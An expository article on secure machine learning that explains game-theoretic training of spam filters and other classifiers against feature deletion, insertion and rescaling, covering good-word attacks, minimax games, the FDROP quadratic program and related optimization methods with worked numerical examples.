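# Secure learning as a zero-sum game: classifiers trained against feature deletion, insertion and rescaling

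## Spam filters, linear classifiers and games between two players

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories, usually with a rule learned from labelled examples. Some inputs come from people who want the rule to fail, such as senders of spam or writers of malware. Secure learning is the study of how to train classifiers that still work against these people. Some of its methods treat training as a game between a learner, who trains the classifier, and an attacker. The learner picks a rule, and the attacker then changes each input in the most harmful way the game permits, by deleting, inserting or rescaling features. Whatever the attacker gains, the learner loses. The founding papers appeared between 2006 and 2010, dealt with simple classifiers and often used spam filters as an example.

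### How a filter scores a message

The common way to present an email to a classifier is to discard the order of the words and keep the counts. The result is a bag of words: a vector x with one entry, or feature, for each of the d words in the vocabulary, where x_j is the number of times word j occurs. A linear classifier has a weight w_j for every word and computes the score w·x = w_1x_1 + … + w_dx_d. Words typical of spam have positive weights and words typical of legitimate mail negative ones. The filter blocks a message whose score is above zero. (A threshold other than zero amounts to one extra feature that equals 1 in every message.)

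Let the label y be +1 for spam and −1 for legitimate mail. The margin of a message is y(w·x), which is positive when the filter classifies the message correctly and grows as the message gets further from being misclassified. The margin is a sum over words, and the term for word j, c_j = y w_j x_j, is that word's margin contribution. Nearly everything an attacker does to a linear filter can be described as a change to these contributions.

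Training chooses the weights. The support vector machine (SVM), on which the first deletion games build, charges each training example a hinge loss of max(0, 1 − margin). An example with a margin of 1 or more costs nothing. A misclassified example costs at least 1, so the total hinge loss is never below the number of mistakes. With n training examples the SVM minimizes

½‖w‖² + C Σᵢ max(0, 1 − yᵢ(w·xᵢ)),

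where ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights and the constant C sets how much training losses matter compared with large weights.

In this example, a filter has a vocabulary of four words and made-up weights. The spammer starts with a message that the filter blocks by a wide margin and tries three edits separately.

| Version of the message | pills (weight 1.5) | free (0.5) | meeting (−1) | thesis (−2) | Margin | Hinge loss |
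|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2.5 | 0 |
| "pills" dropped | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| "thesis" added twice | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | −1.5 | 2.5 |
| "meeting" four times instead of once | 2 | 1 | 4 | 0 | −0.5 | 1.5 |

All three edited messages get past the filter, and a customer can still read them as offers of pills. This is true even of the message that no longer contains "pills", because spammers tend to misspell a telling word instead of cutting it, and the filter does not count "pi11s" as "pills".

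Deleting word j subtracts its contribution c_j from the margin, so the spammer looks for the word with the largest contribution, here "pills" with 3. Multiplying the count of word j by a factor s changes the margin by (s − 1)c_j. For "meeting", the change is 3 × (−1) = −3, which is enough. Insertion needs a separate rule because multiplying a count of zero by any factor leaves it at zero.

Whether repeating a word helps a spammer depends on how the filter counts words. *Blinding POPFile via a single-word attack* (Virus Bulletin, 2006) reported that the filters SpamBayes and DSPAM registered only whether a word appeared in a message, while POPFile counted every repetition. It demonstrated how a spammer could exploit this difference to get mail delivered.

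### What the good-word attack costs

Adding innocent words to spam is called a good-word attack. In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005), Lowd and Meek measured how many words such an attack takes. They trained two filters on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had volunteered to label, with just under 290,000 features, and set the thresholds so that each filter wrongly blocked 10% of legitimate mail. That rate is high, though part of it came from users' labelling errors. One filter was naive Bayes, which takes the logarithm of how much more likely each word is in spam than in legitimate mail and adds these up. The other was a maximum entropy filter, better known as logistic regression, which fits its weights directly to the labels. Once trained, both are linear classifiers, each consisting of a list of weights and a threshold.

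A spammer with no access to the filter has to guess which words to add. Adding random dictionary words made spam easier to detect, because so much spam already contained them that they had become a sign of spam. Words that are frequent in English helped a little, but with most word lists, disguising a typical message took more than a thousand words. Words that are frequent in ordinary text but rare in spam worked far better. With the best choice of source text, adding 112 of them got half of the blocked spam past the naive Bayes filter, and adding 149 did the same against the maximum entropy filter.

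A spammer who can send test messages does even better. He changes a legitimate message into a spam message one word at a time until the filter labels it spam, which gives him a message just over the threshold. He then adds dictionary words to that message one by one, and any word that makes the filter label it legitimate again is a good word. With about 4,300 test messages, this procedure reduced the number of words needed against the maximum entropy filter to 20. A longer search for the strongest words, with about 69,000 test messages, reduced it to 9. Naive Bayes was somewhat more resistant, requiring 59 and 29 words respectively.

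The maximum entropy filter was more accurate than naive Bayes on unaltered mail, missing 31% less spam, but it was easier to fool with test messages. It had larger weights, and its most negative word alone supplied 63% of the score change that the median blocked spam needed to get through, compared with 13% for the strongest word in naive Bayes. When Lowd and Meek retrained the filter with a stronger penalty on large weights, attacks needed 60% to 100% more words, but it was still easier to fool than naive Bayes. Lowd and Meek expected an even stronger penalty to reduce accuracy on ordinary mail.

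The only remedy that worked for Lowd and Meek was frequent retraining. In their trial, the strongest attack cut the amount of spam that naive Bayes blocked by 87% and the amount that maximum entropy blocked by more than 99%. Retraining on a batch of doctored messages brought both filters back to about their original level. But this defence comes after the damage, and it works only as long as the filter's owner retrains faster than spammers find new words. Lowd and Meek said they were assuming, and hoping, that owners would keep ahead.

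### Why past mail is a poor guide

The weakness comes from assuming that training and test data have exactly the same distribution, as many learning algorithms do (Quiñonero Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues, 2008, *Dataset Shift*). Under that assumption, it is sensible to give weight to whichever features helped classify past examples. Suppose that every spam message in the training set contains "pills" once, that half of them also contain "free" once, and that every legitimate message contains "meeting" once and neither of the other words. With a large enough C, the SVM learns weights of 1 for "pills", 0 for "free" and −1 for "meeting", which gives every example a margin of exactly 1. Giving "free" a weight of 1 as well would also bring the training loss to zero, and a message with both words would then keep a margin of 1 after losing "pills". The SVM still learns the less robust filter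 because its squared weights add up to 2 instead of 3.

In other data, the penalty on squared weights does help. If two words always occur together, it splits the weight evenly between them. Globerson and Roweis (2006), in *Nightmare at Test Time*, call this spreading generic because it ignores what may happen to the inputs later. They also note that an informative feature can disappear even without an adversary. "Hurricane" can mark spam in one season's mail and be absent from the next, and a camera can lose pixels that a face recognizer depends on.

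Some learning methods handle data that drift over time, but Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, observe that these methods do not let the drift depend on the classifier itself. A spammer's edits do depend on it. He drops "pills" because the filter gives that word a large weight, and he would change his edits if the weight changed. In their experiment on Ling-Spam, a collection of mail from a linguistics list, an ordinary naive Bayes filter missed 94 of 481 spam messages. It missed all 481 when a simulated spammer who knew the filter could add up to 20 words to each message.

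### Zero-sum games

If the spammer edits messages in response to the classifier, the learner has to anticipate those edits when choosing weights, and game theory is the mathematics of such choices. In a zero-sum game between two players, one player's gain is the other's loss, so a single number describes each outcome. Suppose the learner chooses between a filter that relies mainly on "pills" and one that relies mainly on "free", while the spammer has time to disguise only one of the two words. Each entry below, again invented, is the number of spam messages out of 100 that get through, which the spammer tries to maximize and the learner tries to minimize.

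| | Spammer disguises "pills" | Spammer disguises "free" |
|---|---|---|
| Filter leans on "pills" | 70 | 10 |
| Filter leans on "free" | 30 | 50 |

Suppose the learner moves first and the spammer sees the filter before he acts. The "pills" filter then lets through 70 messages and the "free" filter 50. Under minimax, the learner chooses the option whose worst outcome is least bad, so he installs the "free" filter. If the spammer had to commit first, he would disguise "pills", the learner would respond with the "free" filter, and only 30 messages would get through, 20 fewer than when the spammer moves second.

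Choosing at random can remove that advantage. A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over a player's possible moves. If the learner runs each message through the "pills" filter with probability 1/4 and the "free" filter with probability 3/4, an average of 40 messages get through whichever word the spammer disguises. If the spammer disguises each word with probability 1/2, the average is also 40, whichever filter the learner uses. Neither player can do better by changing only their own probabilities. Rota Bulò, Biggio and colleagues (2016) note in *Randomized Prediction Games for Adversarial Machine Learning* that attackers already randomize in practice, since malware writers use random strings and byte sequences to hide known exploits.

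In secure learning the payoff tables are far larger, because the learner can choose any weight vector and the attacker can make any permitted edit to the n training examples. In the chapter by Globerson, Teo, Smola and Roweis in the volume by Quiñonero Candela and colleagues, the attacker's payoff is the SVM's objective computed on the edited examples, and the learner's payoff is the negative of that value. The learner chooses one weight vector first, and the attacker then chooses the edits with full knowledge of that vector.

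This picture is pessimistic, as the chapter acknowledges, because real spammers may not know the details of the filter. Its advantage is that a bound on the loss from the worst permitted edit also covers every weaker edit, so the learner doesn't have to model what spammers know or how they choose. But the learner may lose accuracy on ordinary mail by guarding against edits that nobody makes. Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, a survey of attacks on machine learning and defences against them, raise the more basic objection that real attackers are not bound by the game's rules, and their aims may differ from the payoff it assigns them. They suggest checking the model against observed attacks, which seems the right test, though it is only possible after deployment.

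### Where the games came from

The first of these games combined two lines of work. One came from optimization and had no adversary. Lanckriet, El Ghaoui and colleagues (2002), in *A Robust Minimax Approach to Classification*, assumed that the learner knows only the mean and covariance of each class, and minimized the largest probability of error that any distributions with those means and covariances could produce. The following year, a technical report by El Ghaoui, Lanckriet and Natsoulis, *Robust Classification with Interval Data*, moved the uncertainty to individual data points. The learner knows only a region around each point, and wants the classifier that does best when every point is in the worst place within its region. Globerson and Roweis describe this work as related to theirs, but explain that their uncertainty is about whether a feature is present at all.

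The other line of research came from security. Biggio and Roli date the first work on attacks against classifiers to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues and Lowd and Meek studied spam filters, although the field is often dated from 2014, when altered images were shown to fool deep neural networks. Dalvi and colleagues were the first to treat classification as a game against an adversary. Their game was not zero-sum, since each side had its own costs and rewards, and each player knew the other's parameters. In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek called perfect knowledge of the classifier unrealistic and gave efficient procedures by which an attacker can learn enough about a linear classifier to construct attacks. Because attackers can learn this much without inside knowledge, the all-knowing opponent in the minimax games is more plausible than it first appears.

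Globerson and Roweis combined the two lines of work in 2006, with an attacker who deletes a fixed number of features from each example. In their survey, Biggio and Roli group that paper with two later ones, by teams under Choon Hui Teo and Ofer Dekel, and describe all three as zero-sum games for learning "invariant transformations" such as the insertion, deletion and rescaling of features. Someone specifies in advance which changes leave the true label unchanged, and training looks for a classifier whose predictions stay the same under those changes, so the transformations themselves are not learned. Recent theory also starts from a class of transformations. *Transformation-Invariant Learning and Theoretical Guarantees for OOD Generalization* (Montasser, Shao and Abbe, 2024) studies learning when such a class connects the training data to the test data, and treats separately the cases in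 which the learner does and does not know the class.

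## Training against the worst transformation in a set

In *Convex Learning with Invariances*, Teo, Globerson and colleagues generalized this kind of training to almost any set S of permitted changes. Each s in S transforms an input x into a new input s(x) without changing the correct label y. In a spam filter, s might replace "Viagra" with "V1agra". In a program that reads handwritten digits, it might rotate an image by a few degrees.

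Most transformations preserve the label only within limits. A 6 rotated far enough becomes a 9, and a substitution combined with an insertion can turn "Viagra" into "diagram". Some preserve only certain labels, since a mirrored 8 is still an 8 but a mirrored 2 is not a 2. S can therefore differ from one example to the next.

If the set is too large, the filter can't learn from some examples. Suppose a spam message and a legitimate message can both be turned into the same text z. The filter gives z a single score, w·z, so the two hinge losses at z are max(0, 1 − w·z) and max(0, 1 + w·z), which add up to at least 2 whatever the weights are. A filter with all its weights at zero already has a total loss of 2 on this pair, so training can't reduce it further.

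As in the minimax games of the previous section, the learner commits to a classifier first and the attacker replies knowing it, here by picking a transformation for each training example separately. (Whether he gains by moving second depends on whether the game has an equilibrium.)

An attacker who chooses a transformation separately for each example is stronger, but his best reply is easier to compute, because he can maximize the sum of the n losses by maximizing each one on its own. Globerson, Teo, Smola and Roweis, in their chapter in the volume by Quiñonero Candela and colleagues, also consider an attacker who must delete the same features from every example. This attacker is weaker, but his best reply depends on all the examples together, and the chapter gives no efficient way to find it when the number of possible deletions is large.

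### The loss

Teo and colleagues allow any number of labels. A classifier f gives a score f(x, y′) to each possible label y′ of an input x, and predicts the label with the highest score. The loss on a training example with correct label y is

l(x, y, f) = sup { Γ(y, y′) [f(s(x), y′) − f(s(x), y)] + Δ(y, y′, s) },

where the supremum, or least upper bound, is over all transformations s in S and all labels y′. The square bracket is the amount by which y′ outscores the correct label on the transformed input, called the margin violation. Δ is the cost of predicting y′ when y is correct, for instance 1 for any mistake and 0 for a correct prediction. Γ is a scaling factor, never negative, that sets how much the margin violation matters compared with the cost. The labels y′ include the correct one, for which the bracket is zero and the cost is normally zero too, so the loss doesn't fall below zero.

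With two labels, this becomes a familiar formula. Let f(x, y′) = ½y′(w·x), let Γ be 1, and let every mistake cost 1. The correct label then contributes 0 and the wrong one contributes 1 − y(w·s(x)), so the loss is

max(0, 1 − min over s of y(w·s(x))).

This worst-case loss is the hinge loss on the transformed input with the smallest margin. If S contains the invented spam message from the previous section and its three edited versions, the worst edit is adding "thesis" twice, which gives a loss of 2.5.

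Δ can also depend on the transformation. Teo and colleagues suggest making it small for mistakes on extremely over-exposed photographs, which are almost impossible to label. This has a limited effect because Γ does not depend on s, so if the classifier scores the wrong label far above the right one on such a photograph, the whole difference still counts towards the loss.

The formula extends a loss from *Large Margin Methods for Structured and Interdependent Output Variables* (2005), which takes the supremum over labels only. In that paper, Tsochantaridis, Joachims and colleagues wanted to predict complex outputs such as the grammatical structure of a sentence. They describe two ways of including the cost, which correspond to different choices of Γ. Suppose one wrong label has a cost of 10 and scores 8 points below the correct label, while another has a cost of 1 and scores half a point below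 it. If Γ is 1, the first contributes 10 − 8 = 2 and the second 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, so training concentrates on the first label even though it already scores far below the correct one. If Γ equals the cost, the contributions are 10 − 80 = −70 and 0.5, so the second label determines the loss. Tsochantaridis and colleagues consider the focus on distant labels a disadvantage of setting Γ to 1. The two choices are equivalent when every mistake has a cost of 1, as in the experiments of Teo and colleagues.

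### Why the loss is convex and what it bounds

A function is convex if its value at a weighted average of two points is never more than the same weighted average of its values at those points. Every local minimum of a convex function is also a global minimum, so a training procedure can't get stuck in a bad local minimum.

The loss is convex in f. For a fixed transformation s and label y′, the expression in curly brackets is a multiple of a difference between two scores, plus a constant. If h is a mixture of two classifiers f and g, with a share t of f and 1 − t of g, the value of the expression at h is t times its value at f plus 1 − t times its value at g. Because the loss is the supremum of this expression over all s and y′, the expression's values at f and g are at most l(x, y, f) and l(x, y, g). The value at h is therefore at most t·l(x, y, f) + (1 − t)·l(x, y, g). This bound holds for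 every s and y′, so it also holds for the supremum, which is the loss of h.

The argument places no conditions on S, Γ or Δ, but it shows convexity only in the scores, while training adjusts the weights. Convexity in the scores implies convexity in the weights for a support vector machine, whose scores are linear in the weights, but not for a neural network.

The loss is also never smaller than the worst-case cost, which is the largest cost the attacker can cause by replacing x with some s(x). Let s\* be the transformation that causes this cost and y\* the label the classifier then predicts. The classifier predicts the label with the highest score, so y\* scores at least as high as y on s\*(x). The margin violation for this pair is therefore at least zero, and it stays so after multiplication by Γ. Adding the cost gives a total of at least Δ(y, y\*, s\*). The loss is at least as large as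 this total because its supremum includes the pair (s\*, y\*).

This proof works only if the supremum includes the correct label. When a classifier labels an example correctly under every transformation, y\* equals y and the cost is zero. If the supremum covered only the wrong labels, the formula could then be negative and would not be an upper bound on the cost.

If every mistake has a penalty of 1, the average loss on the training set is an upper bound on the share of training examples that the attacker can cause to be misclassified. An average loss of 0.1 means the attacker can succeed on at most 10% of them. The bound may be loose, since the spam message above has a loss of 2.5 but the penalty for misclassifying it is only 1. The bound applies only to the training examples and the transformations in S.

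### Finding the worst transformation

These proofs don't require a formula for S, and training needs only a routine that takes an example and the current classifier and returns the pair (s\*, y\*) at which the supremum occurs. If S is a short list, the routine can try every item. If the attacker may rescale a limited number of word counts, the routine can sort the words by how much each contributes to the margin instead of trying every combination.

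Once the routine has found s\*, the learner treats s\*(x) as an ordinary training example. With two labels, the learner reduces a positive loss by moving the weights in the direction y s\*(x), the same step that a support vector machine would take if s\*(x) had been in the data all along. If the loss is zero, the weights need no correction for that example. (At weights where several transformations are equally bad, the loss has a kink and no unique gradient, but any one of them gives a valid subgradient, which is enough for the methods below.)

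The routine must find the worst transformation, which is hard for some sets. If it returns a less harmful one, the computed loss is too low and may no longer bound the worst-case cost.

### Column generation

The learner minimizes the average worst-case loss plus a penalty on large weights,

R(w) = (1/n) Σᵢ l(xᵢ, yᵢ, w) + (λ/2)‖w‖².

This has the same form as the objective of the ordinary support vector machine, with λ = 1/(nC). The difficulty is the number of conditions hidden in the loss, one for every combination of example, transformation and label. If S is infinite, there are infinitely many. Teo and colleagues call exact minimization essentially impossible in that case, and approximate it by column generation, which starts with no conditions and adds them as the attacker finds them:

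1. Start with weights of zero and an empty list of transformations for each example.
2. For the next example, find the worst transformation and label under the current weights.
3. If this pair gives a loss more than ε above the loss from the pairs already on the example's list, add it to the list and solve the training problem again, using only the listed pairs.
4. Go through the examples repeatedly until a full pass adds nothing.

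Suppose the first pair added for the spam message is the version with "thesis" twice, and the retrained filter gives "thesis" a weight of zero and leaves the other weights unchanged. That edit then has no effect, but dropping "pills" or repeating "meeting" still lowers the margin to −0.5, so the next pass adds one of those versions. The lists contain only edits that harmed some classifier during training, which may be a small part of S.

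When the procedure stops, the objective is within ε of its minimum. The final weights are optimal for the listed pairs, and leaving out conditions can only lower the minimum, so the objective computed from the lists is no higher than the true minimum. In the last pass, no example's true loss exceeded its listed loss by more than ε, so the true objective at these weights is at most ε above the one computed from the lists.

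The name comes from the dual form of the problem, in which each listed pair corresponds to a variable, or column. Teo and colleagues treat the transformation and the label together as one complex label, so they can reuse the convergence result of Tsochantaridis and colleagues. By that result, the running time grows as 1/ε², where ε is the tolerance, so a tolerance ten times smaller takes up to a hundred times as long. They say the rate can be improved to 1/ε, which would reduce that factor to ten, but they omit the proof.

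The chapter in Quiñonero Candela and colleagues uses a related procedure, the bundle method for regularized risk minimization (BMRM), which handles all the examples together. In each round it finds the worst transformation of every example and adds up the subgradients. This gives a linear function of w that equals the total loss at the current weights and never exceeds the loss at any others. The next weights minimize the penalty plus the highest of the linear functions found so far, a problem with only one constraint per round. The minimum of this problem is a lower bound on the true optimum, and the true objective at any weights found so far is an upper bound, so the learner can stop when the two are within ε of each other. The number of rounds grows as 1/ε, and the chapter reports that a few hundred at most were enough in practice.

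### One example at a time

Teo and colleagues' other training method adapts Pegasos, which trains support vector machines by stochastic gradient descent. It takes the examples in turn, one per step. At step t it finds s\*(x), the worst transformation of the current example x, multiplies the weights by 1 − 1/t and, if the loss is positive, adds y s\*(x)/(λt) in the two-label case. The updates get smaller as t grows, and no step requires solving an optimization problem over the whole training set.

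After each step, the algorithm shrinks the weight vector if its length exceeds √(2R(0)/λ), where R(0) is the objective at zero weights. The best solution never exceeds this limit, because its penalty (λ/2)‖w‖² is at most its objective, which is at most R(0).

Each step's objective is the loss on its example plus the penalty. Over T steps, the average objective, measured at the weights before each update, is at most G²(1 + log T)/(2λT) above the average for the best fixed weights within the permitted length, where G bounds the size of the gradients. This bound shrinks slightly more slowly than 1/T and is weaker for small λ. Teo and colleagues state the same bound for the average of all the classifiers visited. Convexity would justify that if every step had the same objective, but the objective changes with the example, so the claim seems to need a further argument, such as one based on drawing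 the examples at random.

### Older methods in the same form

Several earlier methods are versions of this game or approximations to it, although their designers were working on image recognition or missing data and did not consider an attacker.

In *Incorporating invariances in support vector learning machines*, Schölkopf, Burges and Vapnik (1996) first train an ordinary support vector machine. They then make transformed copies of its support vectors, the training examples that determine the boundary between the classes, and train again with these "virtual support vectors" included. Teo and colleagues object that the procedure's objective is unclear. It resembles column generation stopped after one round, but without checking which copies are harmful, and each copy has its own loss.

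The average loss over transformed copies can be low even when the worst-case loss is high. If a classifier has no loss on 19 of 20 copies and a loss of 2 on the last, the average is 0.1 and the worst-case loss is 2. An attacker who knows the classifier will use the last copy. Ma, Ganapathiraman and colleagues (2020), in *Convex Representation Learning for Generalized Invariance in Semi-Inner-Product Space*, also prefer the largest violation to the sum when there are very many invariances, and identify this as the principle behind adversarial learning.

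Missing data lead to a different set. Bhattacharyya, Pannagadatta and Smola, in *A Second order Cone Programming Formulation for Classifying Missing Data*, describe an incomplete example by a normal distribution with mean x̄ and covariance matrix Σ, and require the classifier to reach its target margin with probability κ. For a linear classifier and κ above one half, this is the same as requiring the target margin everywhere in an ellipsoid around x̄. The worst point in the ellipsoid has a margin of

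y(w·x̄) − γ√(wᵀΣw),

where γ depends on κ and is about 1.64 for κ = 0.95. A requirement about probability thus becomes a worst-case requirement, and the routine for finding the worst point is a single formula. In tests on three public datasets, Bhattacharyya and colleagues deleted half of the entries in some of the examples. Compared with simply filling in the means, the robust classifier had a slightly lower worst-case error when half of the examples were incomplete, and a clearly lower one when 90% were.

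Rotating an image traces a curve through the space of possible images. In *Invariant Pattern Recognition by Semidefinite Programming Machines*, Graepel and Herbrich approximate this curve by a polynomial in the angle θ, so the margin of a linear classifier is also a polynomial in θ. They require the margin to stay above the target for every angle in a range, and use a theorem about non-negative polynomials to replace these infinitely many conditions with a condition on a small matrix. The worst point on the curve may be an image that isn't in the training data, which they call a "truly virtual" support vector. They tested the method on all 45 pairs of digits, using training sets of 20 images and rotating the two digits in each pair by 10 degrees in opposite directions. The method made fewer errors than an ordinary support vector machine and slightly fewer than one with virtual support vectors,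 though they note that the second difference might be due to how the virtual method selects the examples to transform.

Bhattacharyya and colleagues point out that such methods differ only in the set of points around each example that the classifier must classify correctly. For each set, the middle column of the table shows what the attacker's routine has to do, and the last column gives the type of optimization problem that results if the training problem is solved directly instead.

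| Permitted versions of an example | Finding the worst version for a linear classifier | Direct formulation |
|---|---|---|
| The example itself | Nothing to find | Quadratic program |
| A list of points and all mixtures of them | Try each point on the list | Quadratic program |
| A region bounded by linear constraints | Solve a linear program | Quadratic program |
| An ellipsoid | Use the formula for the worst point | Second-order cone program |
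| A polynomial curve | Minimize a polynomial in one variable | Semidefinite program |

The last two kinds of program are also convex but harder to solve at scale. Teo and colleagues expect their approach to be considerably faster than standard semidefinite solvers, but they do not compare running times. Including the mixtures in the second row does not change the worst case, because a linear classifier's margin on a mixture of points is never below its smallest margin on the points.

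### Handwritten digits

Teo and colleagues tested the general method on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images, with 20 transformations. Twelve shifted the image, by one pixel in four directions and by two pixels in eight. The other eight rotated it by 10 degrees either way, enlarged or shrank it by 0.15, or sheared it by 0.15 either way along each axis. The list is short enough that the routine can find the worst transformation by trying them all.

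They compared three classifiers, each trained on 10, 20, 30, 40 or 50 images of each digit. The first was a standard support vector machine trained only on the original images. The second was trained on the originals and every transformed copy, a total of 500 originals and 10,000 copies at 50 images per digit. The third minimized the worst-case loss. All three used a radial basis function kernel, which treats images as less similar the farther apart they are and allows curved boundaries between classes.

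Both machines that used the transformations were significantly more accurate than the standard one on the MNIST test set. The worst-case machine needed more support vectors than the standard machine but only about half as many as the machine trained on all the copies. Having fewer support vectors makes classification faster, because a kernel machine compares each new image with all of them. The worst-case machine probably needed fewer than the machine trained on all the copies because it puts a single limit on the total influence of an image's transformed versions, rather than a separate limit on each copy.

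Teo and colleagues chose small training sets because knowledge of invariances helps most when data are scarce, so the gain in accuracy may be smaller with more training images. They tested on images that no attacker had altered. The experiment is evidence that the worst-case loss helps a machine learn from few examples, but it doesn't measure how well the machine would withstand an opponent who picks the worst of the 20 transformations for each test image.

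## Deletion of a fixed number of features

Deletion is the simplest edit to analyse because the attacker can only set a feature to zero. In the game of Globerson and Roweis, the attacker deletes K features from every training example and may choose different features for each one. Without this limit, he could delete every feature and leave the learner with no information. FDROP, the method they derived from this game, is a support vector machine trained against the most harmful deletions.

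Features can also disappear by chance, and a learner could prepare for that by averaging over random deletions. Globerson and Roweis chose the worst case instead because a random model may not match how features disappear in practice.

### The attacker's best reply

Let aᵢⱼ be 1 if the attacker deletes feature j from example i, and 0 if he leaves it alone. Together, the weights and the deletions determine the value

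f(w, a) = ½‖w‖² + C Σᵢ max(0, 1 − Σⱼ yᵢwⱼxᵢⱼ(1 − aᵢⱼ)), with Σⱼ aᵢⱼ = K for every example i.

The attacker receives f and the learner receives −f.

The attacker can again maximize the loss of each example separately. There are more than 10⁷⁹ ways to delete 50 pixels from an image of 784, but he doesn't have to search through them. Deleting feature j lowers the margin by its contribution cᵢⱼ = yᵢwⱼxᵢⱼ, whatever else he deletes, so his best reply is to delete the K features with the largest contributions. If sᵢ is the sum of these K contributions, the worst-case loss is

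max(0, 1 − yᵢ(w·xᵢ) + sᵢ).

The table compares two filters on the same four-feature message. Both have a margin of 2.6 before the attack.

| Filter | Contributions | Margin with nothing deleted | K = 1 | K = 2 | K = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concentrated | 2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | 2.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Even | 0.65, 0.65, 0.65, 0.65 | 2.6 | 1.95 | 1.3 | 0.65 |

With K = 1, the concentrated filter has a loss of 0.4 and the even filter still has none.

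Both filters have zero loss under an ordinary SVM, so it selects the one with the smaller penalty on squared weights. If all four features have the value 1, it also selects the even filter, whose squared weights add up to 1.69 instead of 4.12. But suppose the first feature is a word that occurs four times in the message. The concentrated filter then needs a weight of only 0.5 to get a contribution of 2 from that word, and its squared weights add up to 0.37, compared with 1.29 for the even filter. The SVM now selects the concentrated filter. FDROP with K = 1 still selects the even one if C is above about 1.15, because the concentrated filter's loss of 0.4, multiplied by C, is then larger than the difference between the penalties.

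### From a game to a quadratic program

The learner still has to find the best weights. A training problem with a separate constraint for every possible set of deletions would have 10⁷⁹ constraints for a single image. Globerson and Roweis reduce this to about d constraints per example in two steps.

The first step is to allow fractional deletions, so that aᵢⱼ can take any value from 0 to 1 as long as the values for each example still add up to K. This doesn't help the attacker. If he has deleted half of one feature and half of another, he can move the half from the smaller contribution to the larger one without losing anything. Some set of K whole deletions is therefore always among his best replies, and sᵢ stays the same.

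With fractions allowed, finding sᵢ is a linear program: the attacker maximizes a linear function under linear constraints. Every linear program has a dual, a minimization problem with the same optimal value. Here the dual is

sᵢ = min { K zᵢ + Σⱼ vᵢⱼ }, subject to zᵢ + vᵢⱼ ≥ cᵢⱼ and vᵢⱼ ≥ 0 for every feature j.

The number zᵢ is a threshold, and vᵢⱼ covers the part of contribution j above it. Any K contributions add up to at most Kzᵢ plus their excesses over zᵢ, so the expression in brackets is never smaller than sᵢ. It equals sᵢ when the threshold is the K-th largest contribution. For the concentrated filter with K = 1, a threshold of 2 gives the correct value, 2 + 0 = 2, while a threshold of 0 gives 0 + 2.6 = 2.6, which is too high.

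The dual replaces the attacker's maximization with a minimization, so the learner can carry out both minimizations at once. The whole game becomes

minimize ½‖w‖² + C Σᵢ ξᵢ

subject to, for every example i and feature j,

- ξᵢ ≥ 0 and ξᵢ ≥ 1 − yᵢ(w·xᵢ) + tᵢ
- tᵢ ≥ K zᵢ + Σⱼ vᵢⱼ
- zᵢ + vᵢⱼ ≥ yᵢwⱼxᵢⱼ and vᵢⱼ ≥ 0.

Here ξᵢ is the loss on example i, and tᵢ takes the place of sᵢ. The constraints allow tᵢ to be larger than sᵢ, but that can only increase the loss, so at the minimum ξᵢ equals the worst-case loss. The objective is quadratic and the constraints are linear, so this is a convex quadratic program that standard software can solve.

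FDROP has one variable vᵢⱼ for every feature of every example, so its number of variables grows as nd, whereas the ordinary SVM has about n + d. With 50 images of each of two digits, the SVM has about 900 variables and FDROP almost 80,000. Each constraint in FDROP involves only a small share of its variables, and Globerson and Roweis considered the program practical to solve for roughly a thousand examples with a thousand features each.

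### Exactly K or up to K

Globerson and Roweis describe an attacker who may delete up to K features, but their constraint makes him delete exactly K. The two versions differ only when an example has fewer than K features whose contributions to the margin are zero or positive. Under the exact constraint, he must then also delete features with negative contributions, which raises the margin. With contributions of 3, −0.5, −0.5 and −0.5 and K = 2, he would do best to delete only the first, which would lower the margin from 1.5 to −1.5. If he has to delete a second feature, the margin is −1, and the computed loss is 2 instead of 2.5.

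The difference between deleting exactly K features and deleting up to K rarely matters for text or for images with a blank background, because the attacker can use spare deletions on absent words or blank pixels, which contribute zero. It could matter for dense data such as sensor readings, where every feature has a value. Requiring exactly K deletions can then understate the loss, and the result no longer holds for an attacker who deletes fewer. Adding the constraint zᵢ ≥ 0 to the quadratic program fixes this by giving the dual of the "up to K" version.

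### What the weights are made of

The quadratic program has a dual of its own, which shows how the training examples combine into the weights:

minimize ½‖w‖² − Σᵢ αᵢ, where wⱼ = Σᵢ αᵢyᵢxᵢⱼ(1 − qᵢⱼ),

subject to 0 ≤ αᵢ ≤ C, 0 ≤ qᵢⱼ ≤ 1 and Σⱼ qᵢⱼ = K.

The number αᵢ is the influence of example i, and qᵢⱼ is the share of feature j that is missing from that example. If every qᵢⱼ were zero, this would be the dual of the ordinary SVM, whose weight vector is a sum of whole training examples. FDROP adds up examples with parts removed. (The product of αᵢ and qᵢⱼ makes the problem look non-convex, but it becomes convex when one treats each product as a single variable.)

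The shares can be fractions, so the solution may not remove any feature completely. For example, with K = 1, C = 1 and a single training example that has y = 1 and four features all equal to 1, the ordinary SVM gives each feature a weight of 1/4, for a margin of 1. FDROP gives each a weight of 1/3, so the margin is 4/3 and drops to 1 whichever feature the attacker deletes. In the dual solution, α is 4/9 and every q is 1/4, so the single deletion is spread evenly over four equally good targets. This can be read as a mixed strategy for the attacker.

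### The bundle method for large data

The quadratic program soon becomes too large to solve in practice. According to the chapter by Globerson, Teo, Smola and Roweis in Quiñonero Candela and colleagues, an interior-point solver, a standard tool for such programs, needs memory proportional to (nd)² and time proportional to (nd)³. Teo and colleagues put the MNIST program at about 10 million variables and called it impractical. The largest spam dataset in the chapter would need more than 800 million.

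The chapter therefore uses the bundle method BMRM from the previous section, which works on the d weights directly. For FDROP, the worst transformation of an example deletes the K features with the largest contributions. The memory and time for each round grow only in proportion to nd.

The method gives the sequence below when applied to the single example with four equal features. All contributions start at zero, so the attacker's first choice is arbitrary.

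| Round | Feature deleted | Next weights | Lower bound | True objective at these weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First | 0, 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.167 | 0.5 |
| 2 | Second | 0.2, 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 3 | Third | 0.29, 0.29, 0.29, 0.43 | 0.214 | 0.357 |
| 4 | Fourth | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.222 | 0.222 |

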